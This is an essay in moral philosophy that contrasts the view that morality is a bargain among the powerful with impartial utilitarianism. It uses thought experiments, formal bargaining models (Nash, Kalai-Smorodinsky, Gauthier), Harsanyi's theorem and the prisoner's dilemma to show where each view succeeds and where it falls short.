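# Is morality a bargain among the powerful, or is suffering bad in itself?

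## What the two views say

On the bargaining view, moral norms are the terms that parties with bargaining power settle on, or would settle on if they negotiated. A party has bargaining power when it can get better terms for itself, chiefly because it would lose less than the others if talks failed. Impartial utilitarianism is the view that we should bring about the greatest total welfare, counting equal welfare equally whoever has it. The two views disagree when one party holds all the power, but in ordinary life they mostly agree. Both condemn theft and assault among neighbours, because neighbours can retaliate and also suffer when hurt.

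In a hypothetical case, a man lives on a remote island with one captive. The captive is too weak to resist or escape, can do no work useful to the man, and has no friends who will come looking. No court will hear of what happens there, and the man feels no remorse. When he is bored, he torments the captive because it amuses him a little.

An impartial utilitarian can condemn this without knowing anything about the balance of power. The captive suffers greatly, the man gains very little, and he could have spent the afternoon another way. On the bargaining view, the man has no reason to make terms with a captive who can neither offer nor threaten anything, and without terms there is no norm for him to break. A defender of that view can still say that the torment is bad for the captive and that she finds it revolting, but unless she adds something to the view, she cannot say that the man wrongs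 the captive. Some defenders add outsiders who care about captives and have bargained for a rule to protect them, but the case excludes such outsiders. Others imagine a bargain in which the man does not know which of the two people he will turn out to be, but this removes the inequality of power that produced the problem.

### Three claims inside the bargaining view

People who argue for the bargaining view often conflate three claims. The historical claim is that our norms arose from bargains. The metaethical claim is that wrongness consists in breaking the terms of such a bargain. The justificatory claim is that these terms give everyone reason to comply.

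*Plato on Justice*, an extract from Book II of the *Republic*, contains an early statement of the bargain view. In it, Glaucon sets out a common opinion and challenges Socrates to answer it. On this opinion, doing injustice is good for the doer and suffering it is bad, but the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. People who have experienced both, and who cannot do injustice without also suffering it, agree to have neither. Their agreements become law, and they call whatever the law requires just. Justice is thus a compromise between the best position, which is to do injustice and escape punishment, and the worst, which is to suffer it "without the power of retaliation". Glaucon presents this as both the origin and the nature of justice, so his account is both a historical claim and a metaethical one.

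The same speech undercuts the justificatory claim. Glaucon says that anyone able to resist such an agreement would be mad to submit to it. He tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon argues that a just man and an unjust man would end up behaving alike if each had such a ring. The wearer of the ring is in the same position as the man on the island, since nobody can punish either of them. So even if the covenant defines what justice is, the strongest may have no reason to keep it.

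Thomas Hobbes answered this in *Leviathan* (1651) by arguing that nobody is that strong. He held that nature has made people roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others who face the same danger. Everyone therefore has something to fear and a reason to seek terms. A later chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, contains the metaethical claim in a very pure form. Where no covenant has gone before, Hobbes writes, "no action can be unjust", and injustice is simply the failure to perform a covenant. On the island, the captive has no means of plotting and no confederates, so the man has nothing to fear and no reason to covenant, and in Hobbes's sense nothing he does to the captive is unjust. Hobbes's reassurance depended on the empirical premise that no one is strong enough to be safe from everyone else, which is false in this case.

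Real history suggests that the historical claim can be true while the other two are false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people made an actual agreement, sometimes explicit but more often implicit, to enforce white supremacy. Its terms required them to value their own group's lives more highly, to deprive others of effective political power, and to regard themselves as intellectually superior. Carole Pateman had earlier made a parallel argument about men and patriarchy. If Mills is right, a bargain among the powerful produced norms that people taught their children and punished one another for breaking. It does not follow that a white person who broke those norms by sheltering a fugitive slave did anything wrong, still less that the fugitive had reason to comply. Mills and Pateman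 offered these histories to explain and condemn the bargains.

A contractarian can reply that these were bad bargains even by the standard of self-interest, because they excluded people who had a great deal to contribute. That is a fair reply, but it is about the bargains rational people would make rather than the ones people actually made. It also justifies protecting the excluded only to the extent that they can offer some benefit in return, so it gives no protection to the captive, who can offer none.

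David Hume objected that our ancestors' consent does not bind us, so most contemporary contractarians treat the contract as hypothetical. Ronald Dworkin then objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Contractarians usually answer that the imagined contract binds nobody by itself and serves as a thought experiment for discovering what practical rationality requires. If so, contractarianism depends mainly on its claim about what justifies morality.

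Originating in a bargain does not discredit a norm either. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that no theory of how moral beliefs arise had discredited the principles he took to be self-evident, since none had shown that the causes of those beliefs tended to make them false. That is a demanding test, and causes unconnected with the truth might be just as worrying. Still, people may have first condemned cruelty because cruel neighbours were dangerous, and cruelty may be wrong for a different reason.

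### Contractarianism and contractualism

Only some social contract theories are forms of the bargaining view. One is contractarianism, the tradition from Hobbes to the philosopher David Gauthier, in which self-interested parties agree for mutual advantage. Jan Narveson, a libertarian in this tradition, gives two motives for accepting morality, both of which the man on the island lacks: we are vulnerable to harm from others, and we can all gain by cooperating.

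Contractualism descends from Kant, and its best-known contemporary defender is T. M. Scanlon. In this view, the parties want principles they can justify to each person as an equal. The man owes the captive a justification however weak the captive is, and his own amusement is hardly an adequate one. A contractualist can therefore condemn the torment without adding up people's welfare, so someone who rejects the bargaining view need not become a utilitarian.

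The two traditions also differ on where fairness comes from. Contractualists apply a standard of fairness from outside the contract. Contractarians hold that the contract needs a fair starting point to succeed, because people will not reliably keep terms forced on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a resulting dilemma for contractarians. If they rely on a prior moral norm of fairness, it is unclear what the agreement adds. If they put no constraint on the starting point, the result may be a distribution, in John Rawls's phrase, "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier tries to avoid both outcomes by barring parties from bargaining with gains they made by worsening the position of others, though critics doubt that self-interest alone can support this rule.

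### Badness and maximisation

Impartial utilitarians base morality on welfare, which doesn't depend on any agreement. Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), judged every action by its tendency to increase or diminish happiness. He regarded the community as a fictitious body whose interest is the sum of its members' interests. He thought the principle of utility could not be proved, because whatever we use to prove everything else cannot itself be proved. In the best-known statement of the doctrine's impartiality, Sidgwick wrote that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. He meant the good of all sentient beings, regardless of their strength.

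The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One is hedonism, the claim that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic bad. Others are that rightness depends only on consequences, that we must choose the best consequences, that we find the best by combining the values of their parts, and that equal benefits count equally whoever receives them. The claim that the captive's suffering is bad is only part of hedonism. One can accept it and still deny that suffering is the *only* bad thing, along with every other claim on the list.

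Some philosophers make a stronger claim about why suffering is bad. They hold that it is primitively bad, meaning that its badness does not depend on anything else, such as an agreement, a preference or a power to object. This claim still does not require anyone to maximise anything.

Someone can believe that suffering is bad without being a classic utilitarian, as a change to the case shows. Suppose the man broadcasts the torment to a thousand viewers who enjoy it. The captive loses 100 units of welfare and each viewer gains 0.2, ignoring the man's own amusement. The viewers gain 200 units in total, so total welfare rises by 100. If nothing else the man could do would raise it further, a classic utilitarian has to call the broadcast right. Somebody who believes only that suffering is bad can disagree in several ways. She may deny that pleasure in another's pain has any value, give extra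 weight to whoever is worst off, or deny that a thousand small pleasures can together outweigh one agony. She may also hold that nobody may treat a person this way, whatever the total.

Classic utilitarians pursue the largest balance of good over bad, so they will accept more suffering in return for enough additional happiness. The rule "minimise total suffering" would forbid that exchange because it counts only suffering.

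Critics of utilitarianism usually object that it justifies sacrificing the few too easily or demands too much of us. These objections don't help defenders of the bargaining view with the original island case, because someone can accept them all and still think that the captive's pain gives the man a reason to stop.

### What to value and which rules to live by

Some of the dispute may come from using the word "morality" for both a theory of value, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, and a theory of rules, which covers how people should deal with one another, including people who rank outcomes differently. A utilitarian needs both because she lives among people who do not share her values, and she will often do more good by keeping promises and compromising than by fighting for her own ranking.

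Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, distinguishes the two views explicitly in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. Dai lists six positions on whether there are facts about what one should value, and says that the list concerns morality in that sense and not "in the sense of cooperation and compromise". On the first position, most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences because there are facts about which preferences one should have, and successful species tend to discover them. Dai excludes from this position a world where most beings come to share preferences by merging them in a grand bargain. The beings in the two worlds might behave in much the same way. But if there are facts about value, and one of them is that suffering is bad, a captive's pain matters even if no powerful party has ever cared about it. In the world of the bargain, that pain affects the shared preferences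 only if some party with a say cared enough to insist that it count.

Once we separate the two senses, we can say both that the man on the island breaks no rule of cooperation, because he and the captive do not cooperate, and that he has preferences nobody should have. Some bargaining theorists would agree. Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, claims only that distributive justice has a foundation in rational choice, and concedes that this foundation does not extend to the other constraints people traditionally call moral. Bargaining theorists disagree most with utilitarians when they take the terms of cooperation to be the whole of morality, as the metaethical claim implies.

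### Utility and felt welfare

Both traditions use the word "utility", but they mean different things by it. In plain English it means usefulness, as Broome (1991) points out in *Utility*. Bentham narrowed it to usefulness in producing happiness or preventing unhappiness. Economists then took it to mean satisfaction. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, after the 1930s they mostly used it for the order of a person's preferences, so that "x has more utility than y" means only that the person prefers x to y.

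Gauthier also uses utility as a measure of preference. Each possible outcome gets a number, with greater numbers for more preferred outcomes, and a rational person tries to maximize expected utility. Gauthier is strict about what counts as a preference. If I want the largest piece of cake, that is what I prefer, and nobody may credit me with a deeper wish to share. Otherwise he would be assuming the morality he is trying to derive.

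Felt welfare is how good or bad a life feels from the inside, and a measure of preference can miss it entirely. The captive prefers freedom to quiet confinement and quiet confinement to torment, which we can score as 2, 1 and 0. Someone choosing among three films could have the same scores, even though the captive faces agony and the other person only a dull evening. Bargaining theorists generally use a finer scale that also reflects how a person would choose among gambles, but its zero point and unit are still arbitrary for each person, so comparing one person's stakes with another's requires a further assumption. Utilitarians need such comparisons, and philosophers still disagree about how to make them, so this is a real problem for utilitarianism.

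Preference and feeling also diverge within a single life. A person may want to drink a glass of acid because she believes it is beer. She may value her freedom even when it makes her anxious. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked, and many would refuse to plug in even though they would feel better if they did. Preference utilitarians take such refusals seriously because they think satisfying people's preferences is what is good for them, while hedonists count only how things feel. "Total utility" is therefore ambiguous even among utilitarians. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome advises philosophers to stop using "utility" for a person's good, since "good" and "wellbeing" already mean that and the extra term has led to mistakes.

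The ambiguity does the most harm when someone defends a bargain by saying that it raises everyone's utility. In the preference sense, this means that each party to the bargain gets something they rank higher. If a second man with the same tastes landed on the island, the two could agree to take turns with the captive instead of fighting over him, and this would raise both men's utility.

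## How a bargain turns power into a rule

Both men on the island would rather take turns than fight, but they would also accept many other arrangements, such as five days a week for one and two for the other. Which arrangement they settle on depends largely on what each could do if they failed to agree. Game theorists have developed several precise models of how this kind of advantage leads to better terms.

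In a milder case, A and B can make 100 doses of a painkiller if they work together. Working alone, A could make 40 and B could make 10. Each dose gives whoever takes it an hour of relief. Neither cares about the other's pain, so we can let each one's utility equal the number of doses they get.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a bargaining problem by its feasible set and its disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the parties could reach by agreement, including agreements to toss a coin. The disagreement point is the pair they get if talks fail, here 40 for A and 10 for B. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one feasible pair for every such problem. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.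 A will therefore never accept fewer than 40 doses, nor B fewer than 10, which leaves A with between 40 and 90.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, argued that rational parties would choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If A gets x doses and B gets the rest, that product is

(x − 40)(90 − x).

It is largest at x = 65, so A gets 65 doses and B gets 35, and each gains 25. When two people divide a fixed quantity and value every unit equally, the Nash solution splits the surplus in half, and A's share is

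½ × (100 + A's disagreement payoff − B's disagreement payoff).

Each extra dose that A could make alone, and each dose that B can no longer make alone, adds half a dose to A's share in the agreement. Suppose A's equipment improves and B's breaks down, moving the disagreement point to (70, 0). A now gets 85 doses and B gets 15. If A can make all 100 alone, B gets nothing. Nash's theory does not cover this case, because he considered only situations where both parties could gain, but the formula still gives 100 and 0, and A has no reason to accept less.

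Nash showed that only this solution satisfies four axioms. Under *Pareto optimality*, the parties never settle on an outcome when another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other, so A and B do not throw doses away. Under *symmetry*, parties in interchangeable positions get equal payoffs. Under *scale invariance*, the outcome stays the same if we multiply one party's utilities by a positive constant or add a constant to them. Under *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, if some options disappear but the outcome the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

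The axioms quickly settle the painkiller case. Scale invariance lets us subtract 40 from A's utilities and 10 from B's, so that both start at zero with 50 doses to share. Their positions are then interchangeable, so symmetry and Pareto optimality give each of them 25. For less regular feasible sets, Nash rescaled the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product lay at (1, 1). He then enclosed the set in a larger, symmetric one in which only (1, 1) satisfies both Pareto optimality and symmetry. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) must also be the solution for the original set.

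Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. The parties can still differ in power, because the disagreement point reflects what each could do alone. Kıbrıs also describes a weighted version that drops symmetry and lets one party take a larger share of the surplus. With a disagreement point of (40, 10) and weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, A takes 40 of the 50 surplus doses, so A ends up with 80 doses and B with 20. If A has all the weight, A dictates terms and B gets only the 10 doses she could have made alone.

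We can read a bargaining solution as a prediction of what the parties will agree to, as Nash did, or as advice to an arbitrator. Ariel Rubinstein's model of haggling gives the prediction some support. In the model, two people take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and according to Kıbrıs, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as both become more patient. But showing that B would accept 15 doses doesn't show that an arbitrator ought to award her 15, and anyone who wants to derive moral reasons from bargaining has to argue for that further step.

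### Relative concessions

Critics of Nash have often attacked the independence axiom. Suppose B can store only 40 doses, and any more would spoil. She was already getting 35, so the limit doesn't change the Nash solution. But the most she could hope for has dropped from 60 doses to 40, while A could still hope for 90. A might object that B should no longer bargain as if 60 were possible.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's independence axiom with monotonicity, kept his other three axioms, and showed that the new set leads to a different unique solution. Monotonicity requires that if new options appear and the other party's best possible outcome stays the same, you should not end up worse off. Under their solution, each party gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. With the storage limit, A could gain at most 50 and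 B at most 30. The largest fraction they can both have is five eighths, which gives A 71.25 doses and B 28.75. Without the limit, each could gain at most 50 and gets half of that, so the division is again 65 and 35.

Gauthier reached the same formula by thinking about concessions. Each party first claims the most they could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. A party's relative concession is the fraction of their possible gain that they then give up. Gauthier's principle, minimax relative concession, selects the agreement that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. With the storage limit, A and B each concede three eighths. The fractions a party concedes and gains always add up to one, so minimizing the largest concession also maximizes the smallest proportional gain, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does.

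Gauthier argues that the principle is rational because any agreement requires someone to concede at least this much, and no one has to concede more. He also thinks it is fair, since no one benefits by leaving another person with a smaller proportional gain than anyone needed to accept. Both arguments take the disagreement point as given, and Gauthier does not claim that this point is itself just. When the disagreement point is (70, 0), his principle gives 85 and 15, the same as Nash's. The choice between the two solutions matters when the feasible set is lopsided, but B does badly under either if she can do little alone.

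### Why the intensity of suffering drops out

Now suppose that A has a headache and B has severe burns, and that an hour of relief does ten times as much good for B. We record this by multiplying B's utilities by ten. The disagreement point becomes (40, 100), and the Nash product becomes

(x − 40)(900 − 10x).

This is ten times the old product at every value of x, so it is still largest when x is 65. B gets 35 doses, as she did before we knew about the burns.

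A utilitarian adds the utilities instead. The sum is x + 10(100 − x), or 1,000 − 9x, so each dose given to B instead of A raises the total by nine, and the total is largest when B gets all 100. Before the change, every division of the doses had the same total, so a utilitarian had no reason to prefer any of them. As Kıbrıs notes, the sum also does not depend on the disagreement point. A gets nothing, although he could have made 40 doses by himself. If he can refuse anything below 40, B gets 60.

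The Nash division stays the same when B's utilities are multiplied by ten because the Nash solution is scale invariant. The unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so we might have multiplied B's utilities because we learned about her burns or because we wanted larger numbers. The model cannot distinguish these cases because it has no common unit for comparing A's stakes with B's. The intensity of B's suffering is therefore not an input. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also scale invariant, so the same is true of Gauthier's principle.

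Economists who doubt that anyone can compare utilities across people may count this as a strength. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons and argues that we need them for questions about distribution. The painkiller case supports the second claim, because if we cannot say that burns hurt more than a headache, we cannot state the most obvious reason for giving B more of the doses.

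Adding a common unit would not by itself make the bargain utilitarian. Kıbrıs describes an egalitarian solution, due to Kalai, in which the parties' gains over the disagreement point must be equal in absolute terms. This solution is not scale invariant, so B's burns affect the result, but they reduce her share. Each dose helps her so much that she gets only about 15 doses, enough to match A's gain from 85.

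Need can also affect the outcome under the Nash solution in one way, through a person's attitude to risk. Suppose the first few doses matter most to B, so that her utility is the square root of the number she gets. She is then less willing to gamble, and with the same fallbacks of 40 and 10, the Nash solution gives her about 32 doses instead of 35. Kıbrıs reports that, in general, a party does better under both Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's when the opponent is more averse to risk. Someone who badly needs the first few doses is in a weak position to hold out for more, because she can hardly risk losing them.

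### Bargains as weighted sums

Bargaining differs less from utilitarianism than these cases suggest, because every efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum of utilities. A theorem about utilitarianism by the economist John Harsanyi helps explain how much follows from this.

Utilitarians had long added up people's welfare without much argument for doing so. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, write that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took the summing for granted, and that Harsanyi finally supplied a case for it. His aggregation theorem goes back to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population and a set of lotteries over outcomes. It has three premises:

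- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

These premises imply that the overall ranking maximises the expected sum of individual utilities, if we scale each person's utility suitably.

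A coin toss shows why the utilities are added. In the earlier case, where A's and B's utilities equal their doses, suppose the choice is between an even split and a toss that gives all 100 doses to the winner. Each expects 50 either way, so each finds the two options equally good. By the third premise, the options are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking also follows expected utility theory, the value of the even split must be the average of the values of the two lopsided outcomes. A weighted sum has this property, but a product does not, because it gives the even split a value of 50 × 50 = 2,500 and each lopsided outcome a value of 100 × 0 = 0.

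Many people will think that the even split is better. In experiments by Moore, Choi and Levine (*Intuitions of Compromise*, 2024), participants preferred compromises with the largest product to those with the largest sum. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the third premise.

The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's welfare gets. The unit for measuring each person's welfare is arbitrary, so "choose the scale suitably" can mean counting one person's welfare much more than another's. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares this to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count for more. Harsanyi got equal weights from a separate argument about an observer with an equal chance of being anyone.

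Amartya Sen and John Weymark also object that utilities built from choices among gambles may not measure welfare at all. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so there was no precise scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. That may answer their objection, but it doesn't tell us how much weight to give B's burns against A's headache.

Similarly, when the parties can agree to lotteries, any efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. We can plot A's utility along one axis and B's along the other. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, meaning that a straight line between any two feasible points stays inside it. An efficient bargain lies on the outer edge of the set, and because the set is convex, we can draw a straight line through the bargain that touches the set without cutting through it. For some pair of weights, all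 the points on that line have the same weighted sum of utilities and no feasible point has a larger one, so the bargain maximises that sum. If the set had a dent in its edge, an efficient bargain inside the dent might not maximise any weighted sum.

For the Nash solution we can work out the weights from a step in Nash's own proof. Measure everyone's utility from the disagreement point, and divide it by the gain that person makes at the solution. The solution then lies at (1, 1), where the product is 1 and the sum is 2. Suppose some other feasible point had a larger sum. Call it (1 + a, 1 + b), where a + b is greater than zero. By convexity the parties could also go a small fraction t of the way towards it, and there the product would be

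(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab.

For a small enough t this is greater than 1, which is impossible, because the Nash solution already has the largest product. So no feasible point has a sum above 2, and the Nash solution maximises

(A's utility ÷ A's gain) + (B's utility ÷ B's gain).

Each party's weight is one divided by that party's gain. In the painkiller case, both weights are 1/25. When we multiply B's utilities by ten, her gain becomes 250 and her weight falls to 1/250, which cancels the change. A utilitarian would hold the weights fixed and send the doses to B.

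In this sense a bargain is utilitarianism with weights that depend on the parties' positions. A utilitarian first decides how much each person's welfare counts and then looks for the best outcome, whereas in a bargain the parties' positions determine the outcome, and we infer the weights from it. The weights don't simply measure power. With the disagreement point at (70, 0), both parties gain 15, so their weights are equal, as they were at (40, 10), even though B now gets far less. When the edge of the feasible set is a straight line, every division of the doses has the same weighted sum, so the disagreement point alone determines the outcome.

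When the edge is curved, a shift in power can also change the weights. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two factions racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would give the winner control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. Both sides can gain from a compromise because the welfarists can start with the animals the ecologists value least, such as insects. Tomasik scores total victory as 100 and defeat as 0 for each side, and uses each side's chance of winning to set the disagreement point.

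If each side has an even chance of winning, the Nash solution on Tomasik's illustrative curve gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance, it gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89. By the formula above, a unit of the ecologists' utility counts for about 0.8 of a unit of the welfarists' in the first case and about 1.5 units in the second. This change is due only to the odds, since the wild animals suffer in the same way in both cases.

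Tomasik wants to reduce suffering, but he accepts that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". By power he means more than the ability to win a fight. Suppose one faction wants as many paperclips as possible and has twice the power of another that wants staples. We might expect the paperclip faction to get two thirds of the resources. But if the staple faction can fit paperclips inside its staples without losing anything, it can offer to do so in return for more than a third. A weak party can improve its terms this way only if it has something to offer.

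### Threats

So far A and B have each relied on what they could make for themselves. Nash's 1950 model likewise assumed that neither party could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats can play a role.

Suppose B makes her 10 doses in a shed that she and A would not use for their joint work. If A burns it down before the talks, he gets better terms. He can also get better terms by threatening to injure her if they fail to agree, provided she believes him.

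| What A does | Disagreement point | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (40, 10) | 65 | 35 |
| Burns B's shed | (40, 0) | 70 | 30 |
| Burns B's shed and damages his own | (36, 0) | 68 | 32 |
| Threatens an injury as bad for B as losing 20 doses | (40, −10) | 75 | 25 |

In this example, A profits from anything that lowers B's disagreement payoff by more than it lowers his own. If he threatens to injure her, he never has to do it, because she accepts 25 doses as far better than the injury. An outsider would see only an agreement that both parties preferred to having none. The more painful the injury would be, the better A's terms, so her suffering matters to this bargain by giving leverage to the person who can cause it.

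Gauthier's remedy is to restrict what can count as the disagreement point. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he adapts a proviso that Robert Nozick had taken from John Locke. Roughly, you may not make yourself better off by making someone else worse off than they would have been without you. If A burned the shed, we calculate the terms as if it were still standing, so he again gets 65 doses. If 20 of the doses A can make alone depend on equipment he stole from B, and B could make 20 more with it, the proper disagreement point is (20, 30). A then gets 45 doses and B gets 55.

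Gauthier had explained in 1979 why he needed something like this. He imagined a planet with two islands. The Purple People have a prosperous and well-run society, while the Green People live in squalor and are close to collapse. The Purples can reach the Greens and could wipe them out without serious retaliation. Purple utilitarians want the Purples to give up their comfortable life to rescue the Greens. A second party wants to trade with the Greens, taking each side's current welfare as the starting point, and a third wants to leave them alone. The "Hobbists" argue that without an agreement, the Purples would do best to kill the Greens and take their resources. They conclude that this is the true disagreement point, so there is nothing to negotiate.

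Gauthier thought the Hobbists' policy would be wrong even if the Purples had no feelings for the Greens. But he conceded that without a proviso on the baseline he had no defence against the Hobbists' argument. He also classed the proviso as "acquisitive justice", separate from the distributive justice he claimed to have grounded in rational choice.

Self-interest alone seems unable to justify a baseline that excludes threats. A general ban on threats has some appeal, since carrying one out usually hurts both sides, and people who did not know whether they would be making or receiving threats might all agree to it. But A knows he will be making them, so he lacks that reason to agree. B can resolve to reject any terms that start from the wrong baseline, but A can equally resolve to reject any that don't start from his, and the theory of rational choice gives no reason to favour her resolution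 over his.

The proviso may also leave A with no reason to negotiate. Suppose he plundered B until the disagreement point was (70, 0), and that it would have been (20, 30) if he had left her alone. Under the proviso he would get 45 doses, but he can make 70 without her. B gets nothing if she insists on the proviso and 15 doses if she gives in, so a self-interested B will give in. We may well think that A has no right to profit from plunder, but that is a moral judgement about the baseline, and Gauthier set out to derive morality from non-moral premises.

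### A moral minimum from prudence

Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) is a more recent attempt to derive moral terms from prudence. Moehler limits this part of his theory to conflicts in which the parties share no moral ideals and are ready to use violence if they cannot settle. For these conflicts he proposes a "weak principle of universalization". People may pursue their interests only if their opponents can enter the settlement process with at least a minimum standard of living, when the disputed goods allow it. Above that level, relative bargaining power determines how well each person does. Moehler argues that prudent people who want a lasting peace would all agree to this principle.

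Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, deny that rationality leads to this principle or to any other single one. They model the conflict as a repeated game in which the parties must act on the same principle or fight. In the painkiller case, fighting would leave A with 40 doses and B with 10. If A expects B to insist on an even split every time, he does better by accepting it, since he gets 50 doses instead of 40. The same is true of a 60–40 split, or any other that gives both more than fighting would. Each of these splits is rational for both parties once each expects the other to stick to it. Bargaining power, if it is obvious to both, may help them settle on one split, but it does not make the others irrational.

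This argument also counts against the broader idea that rational parties with a given balance of power must arrive at one set of terms. To get the Nash solution, we had to assume either Nash's axioms or a particular procedure for making offers. An established custom might therefore give a weak party better terms than we would expect from her power, or worse ones.

Messina and Wiens then ask whether prudent people would at least prefer Moehler's principle to the plain Nash solution. From a disagreement point of (70, 0), the Nash solution gives B 15 doses, which is already enough if she needs 10 to live. On their reading of Moehler's principle, she would first get 10 doses from the common stock. The two would then bargain over the rest from a disagreement point of (70, 10), leaving her with 25 and A with 75. B would like that, but she has no need to fight for it, and A has no reason to give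 up 10 doses.

If she needs 20 doses to live, the 15 she gets under the Nash solution are too few, and she may well turn to violence. But Moehler's principle would now leave A with only 65 doses, and he can get 70 by fighting. Messina and Wiens prove that in their model, whenever the weaker party's Nash share is too small to meet her basic needs, the stronger party prefers conflict to Moehler's terms.

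Moehler could reply that A's concessions might make later cooperation more productive, so that both gain in the long run. Messina and Wiens answer that this is an extra assumption, and that smaller or larger concessions might work just as well. Moehler also holds that rational people have a fundamental interest in starting negotiations with their basic needs secure. This plausibly describes what B wants, but standard decision theory does not require A to provide that security.

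Even if Moehler were right about A and B, his case for the minimum would not apply to the captive on the island. Like Hobbes's case for the covenant, it depends on the weak being a threat to the strong, and the captive is not a threat to them.

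## Why anyone would keep a bargain they could break

Someone who has made a good bargain may do even better by breaking it. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes gave this thought to a character he called the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is called "injustice". But he thinks everyone has to look after his own preservation and contentment, so he asks why it would be against reason to break a covenant when he stands to gain by it.

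If the Foole is right, the bargaining view has a problem with equals as well as captives. People of equal power would have good reason to make a bargain, but no reason to keep it whenever they could cheat and get away with it.

Hobbes replied that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who declares it reasonable to deceive his allies can keep them only if they misjudge him, and he would be foolish to stake his life on that. This reply works best against a cheat who announces himself. Hume later described a less open one, the "sensible knave", who follows the general rule of honesty but takes advantage of the exceptions. In a passage that Gauthier quotes in his 1979 essay, Hume admits that it will be hard to find an answer that convinces a man who thinks this reasoning needs one.

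### A single exchange

Suppose A has a box of painkillers and B has a box of antibiotics. Each values their own box at 1, the other's box at 2, and both together at 3. They agree to swap by leaving the boxes in two different places at the same time. They will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will learn what happened. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B leaves her box | B keeps her box |
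|---|---|---|
| A leaves his box | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps his box | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B leaves her box, A gets 3 by keeping his and only 2 by leaving it. If B keeps hers, A gets 1 by keeping his and nothing by leaving it. A does better by cheating either way, and so does B. So both cheat and get 1 each, when an honest swap would have given them 2 each. Promising beforehand makes no difference, because it doesn't change these numbers.

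This is a prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists usually illustrate with two suspects deciding whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes a swap of caps with the same structure, and says that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it. Larger groups face it too. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) imagines ten people who can each pay $5 to give everyone in the group, including themselves, $1. If they all pay, each gains $5, but whatever the others do, each is $4 better off not paying.

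Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who punishes cheats. If A expects to pay a fine of more than 1 for keeping his box, he does better to leave it, whatever B does. Gauthier points out that punishment changes the egoist's payoffs but not how he chooses, since he still does whatever benefits him most. Enforcement also costs money, and it fails whenever the sovereign doesn't find out about the cheating.

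### Dealing with the same person again

People can sometimes do without a sovereign if they expect to meet again. Suppose A and B swap boxes every week, and after each swap there is a fixed chance that they will trade again the next week. Each intends to leave a box every time until the other cheats, and never again after that. If A cheats, he gets 3 instead of 2 this week, but 1 instead of 2 in every later week. If the chance of another swap is above a half, there will be more than one later week on average, so he can expect to lose more than he gains by cheating.

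Game theorists call this chance the shadow of the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some have used it to explain why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities, and tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones. In theory, the arrangement collapses if both parties know which week will be the last. They have nothing to lose by cheating in that week, so they both will. That leaves them with nothing to lose in the week before, and so on back to the start. In practice, people who know the length of a long game behave much like people who don't, except in the final few rounds.

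Repetition can support honest swaps, but also many other arrangements. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is roughly that patient parties who are likely to keep meeting can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more, on average, than they could secure if the others turned against them. This is why Messina and Wiens found so many divisions of the same goods to be equally rational.

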